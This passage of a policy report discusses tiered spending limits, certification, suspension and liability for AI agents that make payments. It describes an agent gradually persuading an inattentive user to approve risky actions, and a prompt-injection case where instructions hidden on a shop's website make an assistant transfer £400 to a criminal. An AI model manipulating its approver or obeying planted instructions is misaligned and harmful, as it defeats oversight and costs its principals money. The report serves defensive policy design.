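When the provider identifies principals, the fraudster needs more people's identities to carry out a Sybil attack. Suppose he pays each person $100 to lend him one. If he again keeps half of the spending and has two weeks, he loses money at any limit below $100 a week, compared with $5 when he needed only a cheap credential. If the provider could detect the fraud within one week, the limit could rise to almost $200 without making fraud profitable, which is enough for the grocery assistant.

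The safe limit depends on the price of an identity. If people would lend theirs for $20, as they might where incomes are low, the safe limit would fall to $40, assuming detection takes a week. Even perfect identification can't prevent lending, as mule accounts show. Someone who sets up several companies could also still pass as several principals unless the provider combined the companies' limits.

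Identification also does not stop a fraudster who hijacks honest people's agents, because each of those agents has a real, verified and unique principal. The provider would still need a cap on the total spending of all agents.

Someone must also add up what each principal's agents spend, and India's rules make part of this easier. Khaitan & Co reports that a user can accept spending rights for a given device from only one UPI app, so a single device cannot have several allowances.

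Because the household's bank checks every payment, it could also keep a total for all the agents that spend from one account, whichever apps the household used to link them. It would not see payments from accounts at other banks. If a household had accounts at three banks that each allowed $150 a week, its agents could spend $450 a week.

The right limit would depend on the principal. A hospital with 50 purchasing agents needs a much higher total limit than a household with one, and can probably survive a larger loss. The hospital's limit would be better based on its usual spending and its ability to cover losses than on the number of agents it runs.

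### What a low limit costs

Limits that are too low make agents less useful to honest people. CGAP objects to bank tiers that improve access but restrict the service, and a limit that let a shopping agent buy milk but not a winter coat would have the same fault.

Birch notes that purchases through Meta's agent average over $200, so a cap of $50 or $100 per payment would probably interfere with much of what people want from such agents. But the average doesn't show how many purchases a cap would block. If ten customers each spend $200, a $150 cap blocks all ten purchases. If nine spend $100 and one spends $1,100, the average is still $200, but the cap blocks only one purchase, worth 55% of the total. Before choosing a cap, a provider would need to know what share of purchases falls below each possible amount.

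If the agent can ask its owner to approve purchases above the limit, the main drawback of a low limit is the time the owner spends approving them. Suppose a household would pay 25 cents to avoid each approval, and raising its limit from $100 to $250 a week would save it two approvals a week. The higher limit would then be worth 50 cents a week to the household.

The extra $150 a week would also be at risk. If a faulty or hijacked agent spent its full limit each week for two weeks, the household would lose $300 more under the higher limit. With a one-in-1,000 chance of such a failure starting in any week, the average cost would be 30 cents a week, and raising the limit would be worthwhile. With a one-in-100 chance, the cost would be $3 a week, and the household should keep the lower limit. The costs and benefits are equal at one in 600.

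The best limit therefore depends heavily on how often agents fail. Nobody knows this rate for a new product, and the household in the example would have to tell apart two rates that both look small. A provider that measured losses across many customers could estimate the rate much better than any one customer could.

### Limits that follow measured losses

European payment rules already link a limit to measured losses. For many online payments, a provider must use strong customer authentication, a two-factor check such as a password and a code from the payer's phone. The check takes time, and some customers abandon the purchase.

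*Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the regulation, lets providers skip strong authentication for low-risk payments. The provider's fraud rate for that type of payment must be low enough, and the amount must be below a ceiling that depends on that rate. The provider must also analyse the payment's risk in real time and find no warning signs. A payment above the ceiling can still go ahead if the customer authenticates it, much as a household could approve an agent's larger purchases.

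The table gives the rates published by the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2017). A credit transfer is a payment that the payer's bank sends to the recipient's account. The last column is the ceiling multiplied by the highest permitted rate for cards.

| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers | Average fraud on a card payment of this size |
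|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | €0.05 |

To raise its ceiling for cards from €100 to €250, a provider must cut its fraud rate by just over half. The average loss on a payment at the ceiling then rises only from 13 to 15 cents. Moving from €250 to €500 is harder, because the ceiling doubles but the fraud rate must fall to a sixth of what it was.

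The ceiling depends on the provider's fraud record, not the customer's. According to the EBA, a provider can exempt a card payment of up to €250 only if its fraud rate on card payments is 0.06% or less. A customer who has never had a fraudulent payment doesn't benefit from that record if her provider's rate is too high.

Under Article 19 of *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, the provider divides the value of its unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments by the value of all its remote payments of the same type, over a rolling quarter. It must count fraud even if it later recovered the money. A provider with €100 million of remote card payments in the quarter could have up to €130,000 of fraud and keep the €100 ceiling, or up to €60,000 to qualify for the €250 ceiling.

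The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) gives the most recent figures. In 2024, fraud made up 0.033% of the value of card payments and 0.001% of the value of credit transfers. A provider with those rates on its remote payments could exempt card payments up to €250 and credit transfers up to €500. However, the card figure includes payments in shops, where most card payments take place. Most card fraud is remote, so the fraud rate for remote card payments must be higher. Some providers may therefore qualify only for the €100 ceiling, or for none.

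A card network could apply a similar schedule to AI agents. It could let all agents pay up to $50 without approval and raise the limit to $100 or $250 for products with low measured losses. Developers would then have a commercial reason to fix faults, and the network would not have to predict which agents were trustworthy.

The network would have to measure the fraud rate for a whole product, because one household's assistant makes too few payments. Even if it saw no fraud, the network would need about 2,300 payments to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.13%, assuming the payments were of similar size and independent of one another. It would need about 30,000 to be equally confident that the rate was below 0.01%. An assistant that made ten purchases a month would take 19 years to reach 2,300.

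A small developer could still qualify. If it had 500 customers who each made ten purchases a month, its product would reach 2,300 payments in two weeks and 30,000 in six months. The network would have to wait somewhat longer, because customers don't report fraud immediately. The assumption of independence is a more serious weakness. If a flaw affects every copy of the product but no attacker has found it yet, 30,000 honest payments provide little reassurance.

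The fraud rate is also too narrow a measure of what can go wrong with an agent. If the grocery assistant buys far too many onions, the rate doesn't change, because nobody has committed fraud. A network would need to count unwanted purchases too, and find a way to separate them from purchases that customers merely regret.

*PSD2 risk and reward* (2017), a commentary on the European rules by the payments consultancy Consult Hyperion, points out another weakness. Because the rate is based on value, a provider could have many small frauds and still qualify. An allowance of €130,000 would cover 130 frauds of €1,000 or 13,000 frauds of €10.

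Card fraud in Europe does not currently follow that pattern. EBA and ECB figures show that fraud made up 0.014% to 0.016% of card payments by number in each half-year from 2022 to 2024, about half its share by value. The average fraudulent payment was therefore roughly twice as large as the average card payment. Agents could change this by making small thefts easier to carry out, so a network should track the number of frauds as well as their value.

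Consult Hyperion also notes that a provider loses the exemption if it exceeds the permitted rate for two consecutive quarters. Two quarters may be a reasonable period for a bank whose fraud rate changes slowly, but it is too long for software that can make thousands of payments in an hour. In six months, the fraudster's 10,000 agents could spend $5.2 million at $20 a week each. If they had to share one principal's limit of $150 a week, they could spend $3,900.

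## What should move an agent up, down or out of a tier?

A bank customer usually moves up a tier by showing a better document. An agent has no documents of its own, so a provider would need another reason to raise its limit. The provider might learn more about the agent's principal, see the agent pass a test, or watch it spend small sums for several months without trouble.

Suppose a café uses an agent to order supplies, under the cautious rule that the lowest of the agent's ceilings applies. Proof that the café is a registered company with money in the bank should raise only the agent's identity ceiling, and a passed test or a clean record should raise only its behaviour ceiling.

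### Certificates of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a certificate that an agent would earn by passing a test. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name five levels after the user's role:

1. The user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
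2. The user is a collaborator, who shares the work with the agent and can take over its part.
3. The user is a consultant. The agent plans and acts, but asks for advice and preferences.
4. The user is an approver. The agent makes contact only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
5. The user is an observer, who can read a log and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise intervene.

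The same software could work at several of these levels. At level 3, the café's agent might ask which coffee the owner prefers. At level 4, it would choose the coffee itself and ask only before placing an unusually large order.

An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To get one, the developer gives a third party, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". This is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent won't exceed a particular level. The third party runs its own private tests, then either issues the certificate or asks for changes. The certificate covers one combination of model, instructions, tools and setting, so the developer must renew it if any of these changes.

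Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to measure an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a person or another AI system approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4, and then gives it more help in each round until it succeeds.

That procedure measures how much help an agent needs, but not whether it asks for approval when required. An agent that can complete a $500 order alone might not stop to ask when its instructions require approval above $200. A bank would also need tests in which the agent could finish the task without asking but the rules require it to ask. The certificates remain a proposal, and Feng and colleagues report no trial of them.

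### Capability and permission

A good test result doesn't have to lead to a higher tier. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the oil company ExxonMobil that rates each AI application separately for capability and permission. Capability runs from C1, for software that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, for software that could run a whole operation. Permission runs from A1 to A5. At A1, a person starts every task. An A2 system only advises, an A3 system acts under supervision, and an A4 system pursues a goal within fixed constraints. At A5, the software makes decisions within a policy and nobody supervises the steps.

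An agent's capability sets the highest permission that reviewers may consider. Reviewers then ask how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they can choose a lower permission. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the company should redesign the application before using it.

One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4 work but has only A3 permission, because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. Another helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but may only advise, because installing the wrong equipment in a well is hard to undo. Zheng and colleagues give no error rates for either system, so the examples explain the method but don't show that it prevents losses.

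The company could move the data system from A2 to A3, or back again, without reassessing the system's capability, for example because engineers have become better at reversing mistakes. Similarly, a payment provider could raise the café's limit for suppliers that accept returns, even if the agent hadn't improved.

Permission can also depend on the action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the software company Dayos divides its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer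 must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

A single agent therefore works under three sets of permissions on the same day. A shopping agent could similarly buy returnable goods without approval but ask before paying for a non-refundable ticket.

### Suspension, revocation and return

A permanent certificate would soon be out of date. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, outlines a cycle of six states: uncertified, provisionally certified, fully certified, under review, suspended and revoked. Unusual behaviour or a decision by the scheme's governing body could move an agent from one state to another. Each capability tier would also correspond to a set of roles the agent may hold.

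Ruan wants designers to prove that the rules always let an agent regain full certification once it works properly again after a repair, and never let anyone name a revoked agent in a new contract. Without the first guarantee, one false alarm could exclude an honest agent permanently.

This is a research agenda, and Ruan lists many gaps, including standard tests, the thresholds for each move and the evidence an agent would need for reinstatement. Designers also have to decide what happens to an agent's unfinished transactions. If a provider suspends the café's agent on Tuesday, someone must decide whether to accept the milk it ordered for Wednesday.

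*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several reasons besides misconduct to withdraw a credential: the end of a task, a leaked credential, tampering with the agent's memory, and changes to its model or instructions. An agent can also gain powers without any change to its code. If a developer approves an agent to read a calendar and later connects it to a payment tool, the original approval no longer describes what the agent can do. The paper recommends fresh approval whenever an agent gains a tool.

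*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes publishing revocations in a log open to operators, regulators and insurers, but some people may still learn of a revocation late. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, at common law, a principal who revokes an agent's authority may still be bound by the agent's dealings with a third party who doesn't know about the revocation. If the café revokes its agent's authority at noon but the dairy doesn't learn of this until 12:05, the café may be bound by an order the agent placed at 12:03. A record of when each party received the notice would at least show how long the delay lasted.

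A provider might also suspend agents for its own benefit, since some agents move deposits away from banks that pay little interest. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would allow suspension for documented problems such as fraud, abnormal load or a privacy breach. Where the risk is disputed or fixable, the agent's side should receive notice, a chance to fix the problem, an appeal and a route to recertification. These safeguards take time, so a provider should be able to stop a suspicious payment immediately and hear the appeal afterwards.

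### Why newcomers start with little trust

Low limits for all new agents are hard to avoid where people can easily change their names, though they may seem unfair if most new agents are honest. The economists Friedman and Resnick explain why in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*. Someone who cheats can discard the bad reputation and return as a newcomer. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have built a reputation.

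Suppose a trader can gain $100 by cheating once. If others treat newcomers as well as established traders, the trader can cheat, change names and lose nothing. But if newcomers earn $10 less than established traders on each of their first 12 deals, changing names costs $120, which is more than the trader gains by cheating. Honest newcomers also lose $120, which is the social cost in the paper's title.

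Friedman and Resnick model a large number of players who meet at random, have limited lifespans, can change their identities and occasionally make mistakes. They prove that no equilibrium in this model, meaning a situation where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, sustains significantly more cooperation than the one in which newcomers pay dues.

The theory fits agents well because an agent's name may be just a cryptographic key, which software can replace in a moment. A low starting limit is a form of dues and does not imply that the provider thinks a particular agent is dishonest.

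The result depends on names being easy to replace. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of university lecture slides on the paper, lists paying for identifiers and committing to an identifier as further topics. A bank can get some of the same benefit by attaching an agent's record to the agent's verified principal. The café could not then escape a history of unpaid bills by creating a new key. If the café had always paid, its second agent could start with a higher ceiling for identity, though the bank would still need evidence that the new software could shop.

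### Small purchases and large ones

Dues discourage a cheat who wants to take a little money and leave, but they work less well against one who is willing to wait. Lenders call the human version bust-out fraud, in which a borrower repays small debts to build a clean record and a higher credit limit, then borrows as much as possible and disappears.

Software lets a fraudster wait for a higher limit with little effort. Suppose a provider gives each new agent $20 a week on credit and raises this to $500 after 12 weeks without a missed payment. A fraudster has an agent spend $20 a week, pays the bill and resells the goods for half price, which costs him $120 over the 12 weeks. After the promotion, he spends $1,000 in two weeks, pays nothing and resells the goods for $500, for a net profit of $380. To make the scheme unprofitable, the provider would have to cap the higher limit at $120 a week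 or require a much longer payment record.

Even if an agent is honest, a clean record on small purchases is weak evidence that it can handle large ones. If it has made 50 purchases of about $40 without an error, and the purchases were independent, the provider can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 6% of similar purchases. That estimate may not hold for a $2,000 oven, which could require the agent to compare warranties and arrange installation. Attackers also have more reason to target an agent once it can spend $2,000, so the promotion itself may raise its failure rate.

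A provider could reduce the problem by raising limits in small steps and giving most weight to purchases near the current limit. It could also let an agent on a low tier propose larger purchases for its owner to approve. If the owner accepted 20 large orders without changing them, the provider would have some evidence of how the agent handles large orders without letting it place any alone. This wouldn't expose a patient fraudster, particularly one who was also the owner. To protect itself from that kind of fraud, the provider needs a verified principal from whom it can recover the money.

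### When the model changes

A record also becomes less reliable when the agent's software changes. Suppose the café's agent has made 2,000 good purchases and its developer then replaces the model. The owner, suppliers and budget are the same, but the new model may misread orders that the old one handled correctly.

Resetting an agent's whole record whenever its model changes would be safe in the short term, but it would discourage developers from installing improvements. A developer might keep a model with a known weakness because switching to a safer one would send every customer's agent back to the lowest tier. Keeping the whole record, however, would let a developer earn a high limit with a careful model and then switch to a cheap one.

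Ruan suggests that a shorter set of tests would be enough after a small update that preserved the agent's tested behaviour. A change of architecture would require full certification and a new identifier, and the other parties to the agent's existing contracts would have to agree before those contracts passed to the updated agent. IMDA similarly suggests a light review for a refined instruction, but a full review for a new model or a change in the agent's autonomy.

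The best approach is probably to keep separate records for the owner and the agent. The café's history of paying its bills should still count after any update, but the agent's purchasing history should count for less after a change of model. If the café sold its agent to a stranger, the software's test results might still be useful, but the café's payment history would not.

A developer could rebuild the purchasing record by first releasing the new model to a few customers. If a product has 100,000 customers who each make ten purchases a month, a trial with 1% of them would take about a week to produce the 2,300 purchases needed to test for a fraud rate below 0.13%. For a product with 500 customers, 1% is five people, and the same trial would take almost four years. A small developer would have to give the new model to all its customers at once or rely more on tests, so a strict reset rule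 would favour large companies.

The provider also has to know when the model has changed. Many developers rent a model from another company, which may update it without telling them. Ruan proposes regularly sending the model a set of test questions and watching for a shift in its answers. A large shift would suspend the agent until it passed new tests. The method would take time to detect some changes and would sometimes raise false alarms. Ruan leaves both the delay and the false alarm rate to future research.

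### Approval above an amount

Changes of tier happen over weeks, but some payments need immediate attention. The simplest rule is that a person must approve any payment above a set amount. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend this partly because some payments cannot be reversed once they are legally final. IMDA would also require approval for irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and would let users set their own threshold for purchases.

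Davidovic and Tourpe warn that human review is not sufficient alone. A cluster of failures can make review difficult, but so can requests that arrive one at a time, if nearly all of them are fine. Suppose an owner receives two requests a week and one in 500 is bad. She will see a bad one about every five years, after approving hundreds of good ones, and by then she may be approving them without reading.

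IMDA warns that people tend to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has performed reliably. A clean record can therefore make people less likely to catch the agent's first serious mistake. Feng and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change a request and how long they take. A reviewer who approves everything within two seconds is probably not checking. But a low rejection rate could also mean that the agent makes few bad requests. A provider could find out which is true by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that a careful reviewer would reject.

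Fewer and clearer requests would help as well. "Pay $1,400 to a supplier you have never used" is easier to judge than a page of technical records. People can also approve a group of payments in advance. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, where the human resources director authorises each monthly run. She sets a ceiling equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any payment outside the authorisation. This takes one decision a month, but a wrong payment that fits under the ceiling could still go through.

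IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if nobody is available to approve it. That is sensible for a café's order of napkins. Refusing a wage payment could do real damage, so the café would need a second person who could approve urgent payments.

### Pauses and graduated shutdown

Some dangerous payments are too small to need approval. A hijacked agent might place thirty $40 orders in an hour, each of which looks normal. A provider could catch this by comparing the agent's spending with its usual pattern and pausing the agent when the difference is large.

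Most pauses triggered by a fraud detector would probably affect honest purchases. Suppose agents make 10 million purchases a month and one in 10,000 is fraudulent. A detector that catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest purchases would stop 900 frauds and about 50,000 honest purchases. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Suspending an agent for a week after each alarm would do more harm than the fraud, but holding one payment until the owner answered a message might be acceptable.

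The response should therefore become stronger as the evidence does. IMDA would leave minor alerts for a scheduled review, halt an agent temporarily for more serious ones, and terminate it only after a catastrophic failure or a takeover. A payment provider could first hold the payment and then block the suspicious supplier. If the trouble continued, it could cut the agent's limit and finally suspend the agent. If several agents on the same version of a product failed in the same way, the provider could suspend that version and leave other versions running.

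Davidovic and Tourpe also favour graduated responses over a single "kill switch" that stops everything. A central switch can fail, and an attacker who took control of it could shut down thousands of honest businesses. Davidovic and Tourpe would instead put controls at several points in the payment system, specify who may use each one, and record every use. Stock exchanges and brokers can already interrupt automated trading, but their methods depend on regulated firms with clear responsibility. An agent that works across several platforms may have no such firm in charge of it.

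### One purchasing agent in three tiers

The table applies these ideas to the café's agent, using illustrative figures. The agent spends the café's own money. Payments the owner approves individually do not count towards the weekly limit or the hourly pause.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A signed mandate from an owner whom the bank has verified | The same, plus a passed test against dishonest sellers and eight weeks without an unresolved dispute | The same, plus company accounts, a six-month record and 20 large orders that the owner approved unchanged |
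| Permissions | Returnable goods from three named suppliers | Returnable goods from any supplier the bank has verified | Any lawful supplies, with approval for new suppliers and non-refundable goods |
| Limit without approval | $50 a payment, $100 in any seven days | $200 a payment, $500 in any seven days | $1,000 a payment, $2,500 in any seven days |
| Trigger for a pause | More than $50 in an hour | More than $250 in an hour | More than $1,250 in an hour |
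| Trigger for moving down | None, as this is the lowest tier | A new model or payment tool, until the agent passes a new test | The same, or a serious error that the owner reports |
| Trigger for suspension | Stolen key, tampering or the end of the mandate | The same | The same |

The agent starts in January. In its third week it finds a $140 sack of coffee, which is above its limit, so it asks the owner, who approves. By March it has passed the test and completed eight weeks without a dispute, and the provider moves it to tier 2. It reaches tier 3 in September.

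In October the developer installs a new model. The provider returns the agent to tier 2 but keeps the café's accounts and payment history on file, so the agent only has to pass the test again. A week later, before the test is complete, a criminal takes over the website of a supplier the agent already uses, and the agent begins placing $150 orders there every few minutes. The second order would take the hour's total to $300, so the provider holds it and messages the owner. She rejects it, which limits the café's loss to at most $150, and the provider blocks the supplier for all its customers.

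If the criminal had also altered the agent's memory, the provider would suspend the agent. The developer would have to restore a clean copy and pass the test again. The agent would then restart at tier 1 and, because the café had done nothing wrong, return to tier 2 after eight weeks without trouble.

If the attack had come in September, when the agent was in tier 3, eight orders would have gone through before the pause, for a loss of $1,200. A café that rarely spends more than $500 a week gains too little from tier 3 to justify that risk, so the provider should promote an agent only when its owner asks for the higher limit.

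## Who would assign the tiers, and who pays when an agent goes wrong?

In tiered banking, a bank checks the customer and chooses her tier, a supervisor inspects the bank, and the bank pays a fine if its checks were poor. Most countries have not decided who would do any of these jobs for agents. In July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published *The Mills Review*, a study by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. The review explains that Britain does not define an agent's identity, require anyone to verify it, or keep a registry of the companies that operate agents. A British bank that receives a payment request from an agent may be unable to tell the agent from an impostor.

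### Banks, networks or a public registry

The household's bank is the obvious candidate to assign tiers. It has already verified the household's identity, it can add up what the agents spend from the household's account, and a regulator already inspects it.

The bank knows much less about the software. Suppose 40 banks each have 10,000 customers who use the same shopping assistant, and the assistant averages one bad purchase a week at each bank. A model update triples the rate. Each bank now sees about three bad purchases a week, but it would see three or more by chance in about one ordinary week in 12, so it has little reason to act. Anyone who could see all 40 banks' data would notice the weekly total jump from about 40 to about 120. Mills describes the same problem with shared models, where each firm may notice only marginal signals because the pattern shows up only across firms.

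A card network could measure a product's record across many banks and withdraw the product's credential from all of them at once. Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, has a know-your-agent framework with Visa and Mastercard. A scheme with members that large could reach more shops than any single bank's, and the companies could start it without waiting for legislation.

Mills sees several drawbacks in leaving the job to private companies. They are developing one family of standards for shopping and payments and another for identity inside businesses, and the systems don't work together. If a household cancelled its assistant's permission on one platform, the assistant might still be able to pay through another. Each network would set its own rules on who was liable for a loss, and regulators would learn only what the networks chose to disclose.

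A public registry could reduce this fragmentation. A state body would record who operates each agent and who owns the operator, much as India's payment network plans to do for agents on its system. Any bank or shop could consult the same record, and a cancelled registration would apply everywhere. But registering an agent is much easier than grading it. Mills wants Britain's FCA to develop its own ability to assess AI models, but not to become a certification body. The FCA therefore seems unlikely to decide whether a grocery assistant performs well enough for a higher tier.

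It is probably best to divide the work according to who has the evidence. The bank would vouch for the household and enforce the limit. Networks would measure how each product performs, and independent testers would assess products too new to have a record. A public body would keep the registry and supervise the others. This involves more organisations than tiered banking does, so the household should be able to take any complaint to its bank and leave the bank to pursue the other organisations.

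### Gatekeepers and their rivals

Companies that could grade agents may also compete with or lose money to them. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* relays a report that Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site, while Walmart has invited outside agents in through its own gateway and United Airlines has banned transactions by unauthorised bots. Amazon may want to protect its customers from fraud, but it also has less influence over what people buy when someone else's software compares its prices with a rival's. An outsider can't easily tell which motive matters more.

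The companies that make popular agents could become gatekeepers too. The law firm Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) highlights Mills's point that the service interpreting a customer's wishes may determine which providers she sees and how the trade-offs between them are explained. A network that gave one large company's agent a high tier and kept smaller rivals' agents on a low one would strengthen that company's influence over banks and shops as well.

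Small developers could be at a disadvantage even if every gatekeeper was fair. Mills expects separate private standards to favour established firms, because small ones find it harder to meet several sets of requirements. If five networks each demanded their own $20,000 security review, the developer with 500 blind customers would pay $200 per customer, compared with $40 for a single review. Networks could avoid most of this extra cost by accepting one another's reviews, although a network with strict tests would worry that developers would choose the most lenient reviewer.

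Whether a developer should be given reasons for a refusal depends partly on the gatekeeper's size. A small bank's refusal cuts the developer off only from that bank's customers, who can switch banks, while a refusal by Visa could shut it out of most shops in a country. Singapore already expects banks to document their decisions on limited-purpose accounts and to offer former offenders a review. A developer whose whole business depends on a large network's decision seems to deserve at least as much.

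The main objection to explanations is that a fraudster who is told exactly which pattern of payments exposed his agent will change the pattern. But a network could name the requirement that an agent failed without publishing the test. For example, it could tell a developer that its agent paid dishonest sellers in 12 of 200 trials, but keep the sellers' web pages secret.

An appeal also needs someone independent to hear it. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between financial firms and their customers, so the household could take a complaint about its bank there. The developer is usually not the bank's customer and might have to rely on competition law alone. A competition case can take years, by which time a small developer may have closed. A quick appeal to an independent panel would be more useful. The agent would keep a low limit in the meantime unless there was evidence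 of fraud.

### British policy in 2026

Mills recommends that the FCA consider leading the development of a "trusted framework" for agents in finance. It would set minimum conditions for an agent that acts for a consumer, including valid instructions, a link to someone's identity, and a mandate that others can check, with a defined scope, limits and a way to revoke it. He sets out four ways to build it:

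1. The FCA could develop a protocol for firms to follow when they build agents.
2. An industry committee could write standards, with the FCA's input, as part of Open Finance, a programme for sharing data securely across products such as savings, pensions and insurance.
3. The FCA could work on common principles with standard-setters abroad.
4. Several British regulators could develop a protocol for the whole economy.

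Mills prefers the second option, partly because it would cover more than payments, and thinks it could be combined with the first. He concedes that Open Finance may develop more slowly than people adopt AI. The fourth option could bring the largest benefits but might exceed the FCA's powers.

In October, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer announced the regulator's next step in the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). The planned framework will cover agents' identity and delegated authority, as well as accountability and payment execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

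The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the FCA and the British regulators for competition, data protection and communications. On 30 October its members issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explaining how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November they wrote to ministers about their work and what they expect of firms (DRCF, 2026). KBY Technologies, drawing on published accounts, reports that the regulators want firms to check before launch whether they need authorisation, and that banks keep their obligations to customers who act through an agent.

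Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, welcomes the letter but criticises the government for not publishing its own position on agents that use public services. He doesn't want rules written for shopping to govern those services by default. The same concern applies to credentials, since a card network's tier might be a reasonable basis for accepting a grocery order but a poor one for deciding whose agent may apply for a disability benefit.

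The FCA followed the letter with guidance for firms in late November. Albu reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) that a firm remains responsible for an AI system it bought from someone else. When a customer uses their own agent, the firm should work out how to recognise it, what it may do, and how the customer can get help. The firm should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities would follow. A technology company cannot avoid authorisation by describing itself as a technology provider. On 30 November the FCA added examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits, O'Hanlon reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026).

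This guidance lets each firm decide whether to accept agents, so a cautious bank still has an incentive to refuse them all. The FCA plans a "policy sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers, which could address that incentive.

### American policy

Congress has discussed AI agents that make payments mostly as part of wider debates. On 2 September 2026 the House Financial Services Committee held a general hearing on growth, with witnesses from a stablecoin issuer, a state bankers' association and the New York Stock Exchange (House Financial Services Committee, *Strengthening the American Economy*, 2026). Heath Tarbert, president of the stablecoin issuer Circle, argued that agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock. Shopifreaks' *Circle president Heath Tarbert tells House lawmakers that AI payment agents need* (2026) reports his warning that without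 American rules, agents might use dollar stablecoins from abroad with weaker backing. Circle would benefit if agents used its stablecoin instead.

Representative Bryan Steil asked whether the automated contracts that would settle agents' payments need more work. Lawmakers also raised the identity checks needed when software starts a payment, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). At an earlier hearing, Representative Bill Foster worried that the law might be too uncertain for cases where an agent's payment goes wrong, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

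The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards body, is also working on agent identity. It could describe how an agent should prove who it belongs to, but its standards are generally voluntary, and it does not license banks or decide who bears a loss.

### One household, two losses

Suppose a British household lets its assistant spend up to £150 in any seven days at three shops. On Monday the assistant misreads a recipe and orders £90 of fresh onions. On Thursday it follows instructions that a criminal has hidden on one shop's website and sends £400 by bank transfer to the criminal's account.

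The household probably bears the cost of the onions. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a customer can consent to a single payment or a series of payments, and this order was within the household's rules. The bank paid the right shop the right amount, and the shop delivered what the assistant ordered. British consumers can cancel most online purchases, such as washing powder, within 14 days, but not food that spoils quickly.

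The household might have a claim against the company that supplied the assistant, depending on the contract and on how well a court would expect such software to shop, which is far from settled. The household would also need a record of how the assistant came to order the onions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to keep such records.

Who pays for the £400 transfer depends on where the limit was held. If the bank held the mandate and failed to enforce it, the payment was outside what the household had agreed to. A British bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank would probably have to refund the £400 and could try to recover it from the criminal or the developer. EU law is similar, because the British regulations implemented an EU directive.

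If the limit existed only in the household's instructions to the assistant, and the assistant used the household's banking password, the bank would have seen a normal payment. Use of the right password doesn't automatically prove that the household consented. But the bank could argue that the household had given the assistant power to make payments, or had been grossly negligent in sharing the password, so neither side could be confident of winning.

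Another set of rules covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives a customer into making a bank transfer. British payment firms must reimburse most consumers who lose money this way. In this case, however, the criminal deceived the software, and the household knew nothing about it. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, expects that regulators will need to extend these rules to agents that criminals manipulate. Regulators would also have to decide whether the developer should pay when the weakness was in its software.

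The table adds a smaller fraud, in which the criminal takes only £55 and the week's total stays below £150. It assumes that the criminal gets the assistant to pay him as if he were the approved shop.

| What the assistant does | Who probably bears the loss now | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Buys £90 of unwanted onions, within the limit | The household | Whether the assistant's supplier owes compensation |
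| Transfers £400 to a criminal, over a limit the bank held | The bank | Whether the bank can recover the money from the developer |
| Transfers £400 to a criminal, over a limit only the assistant held | The household or the bank | Whether the household consented, or was grossly negligent |
| Transfers £55 to a criminal, within the limit | The household, unless the fraud scheme applies | Whether deceiving an agent counts as deceiving its owner |

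The limit therefore affects who pays as well as how much anyone can lose. If the household had agreed to £500 a week, the £400 transfer could have been within the agent's mandate, and the loss might have moved from the bank to the household. A bank could reduce its own liability by encouraging customers to choose high limits, which is a reason not to let banks set the top limit alone.

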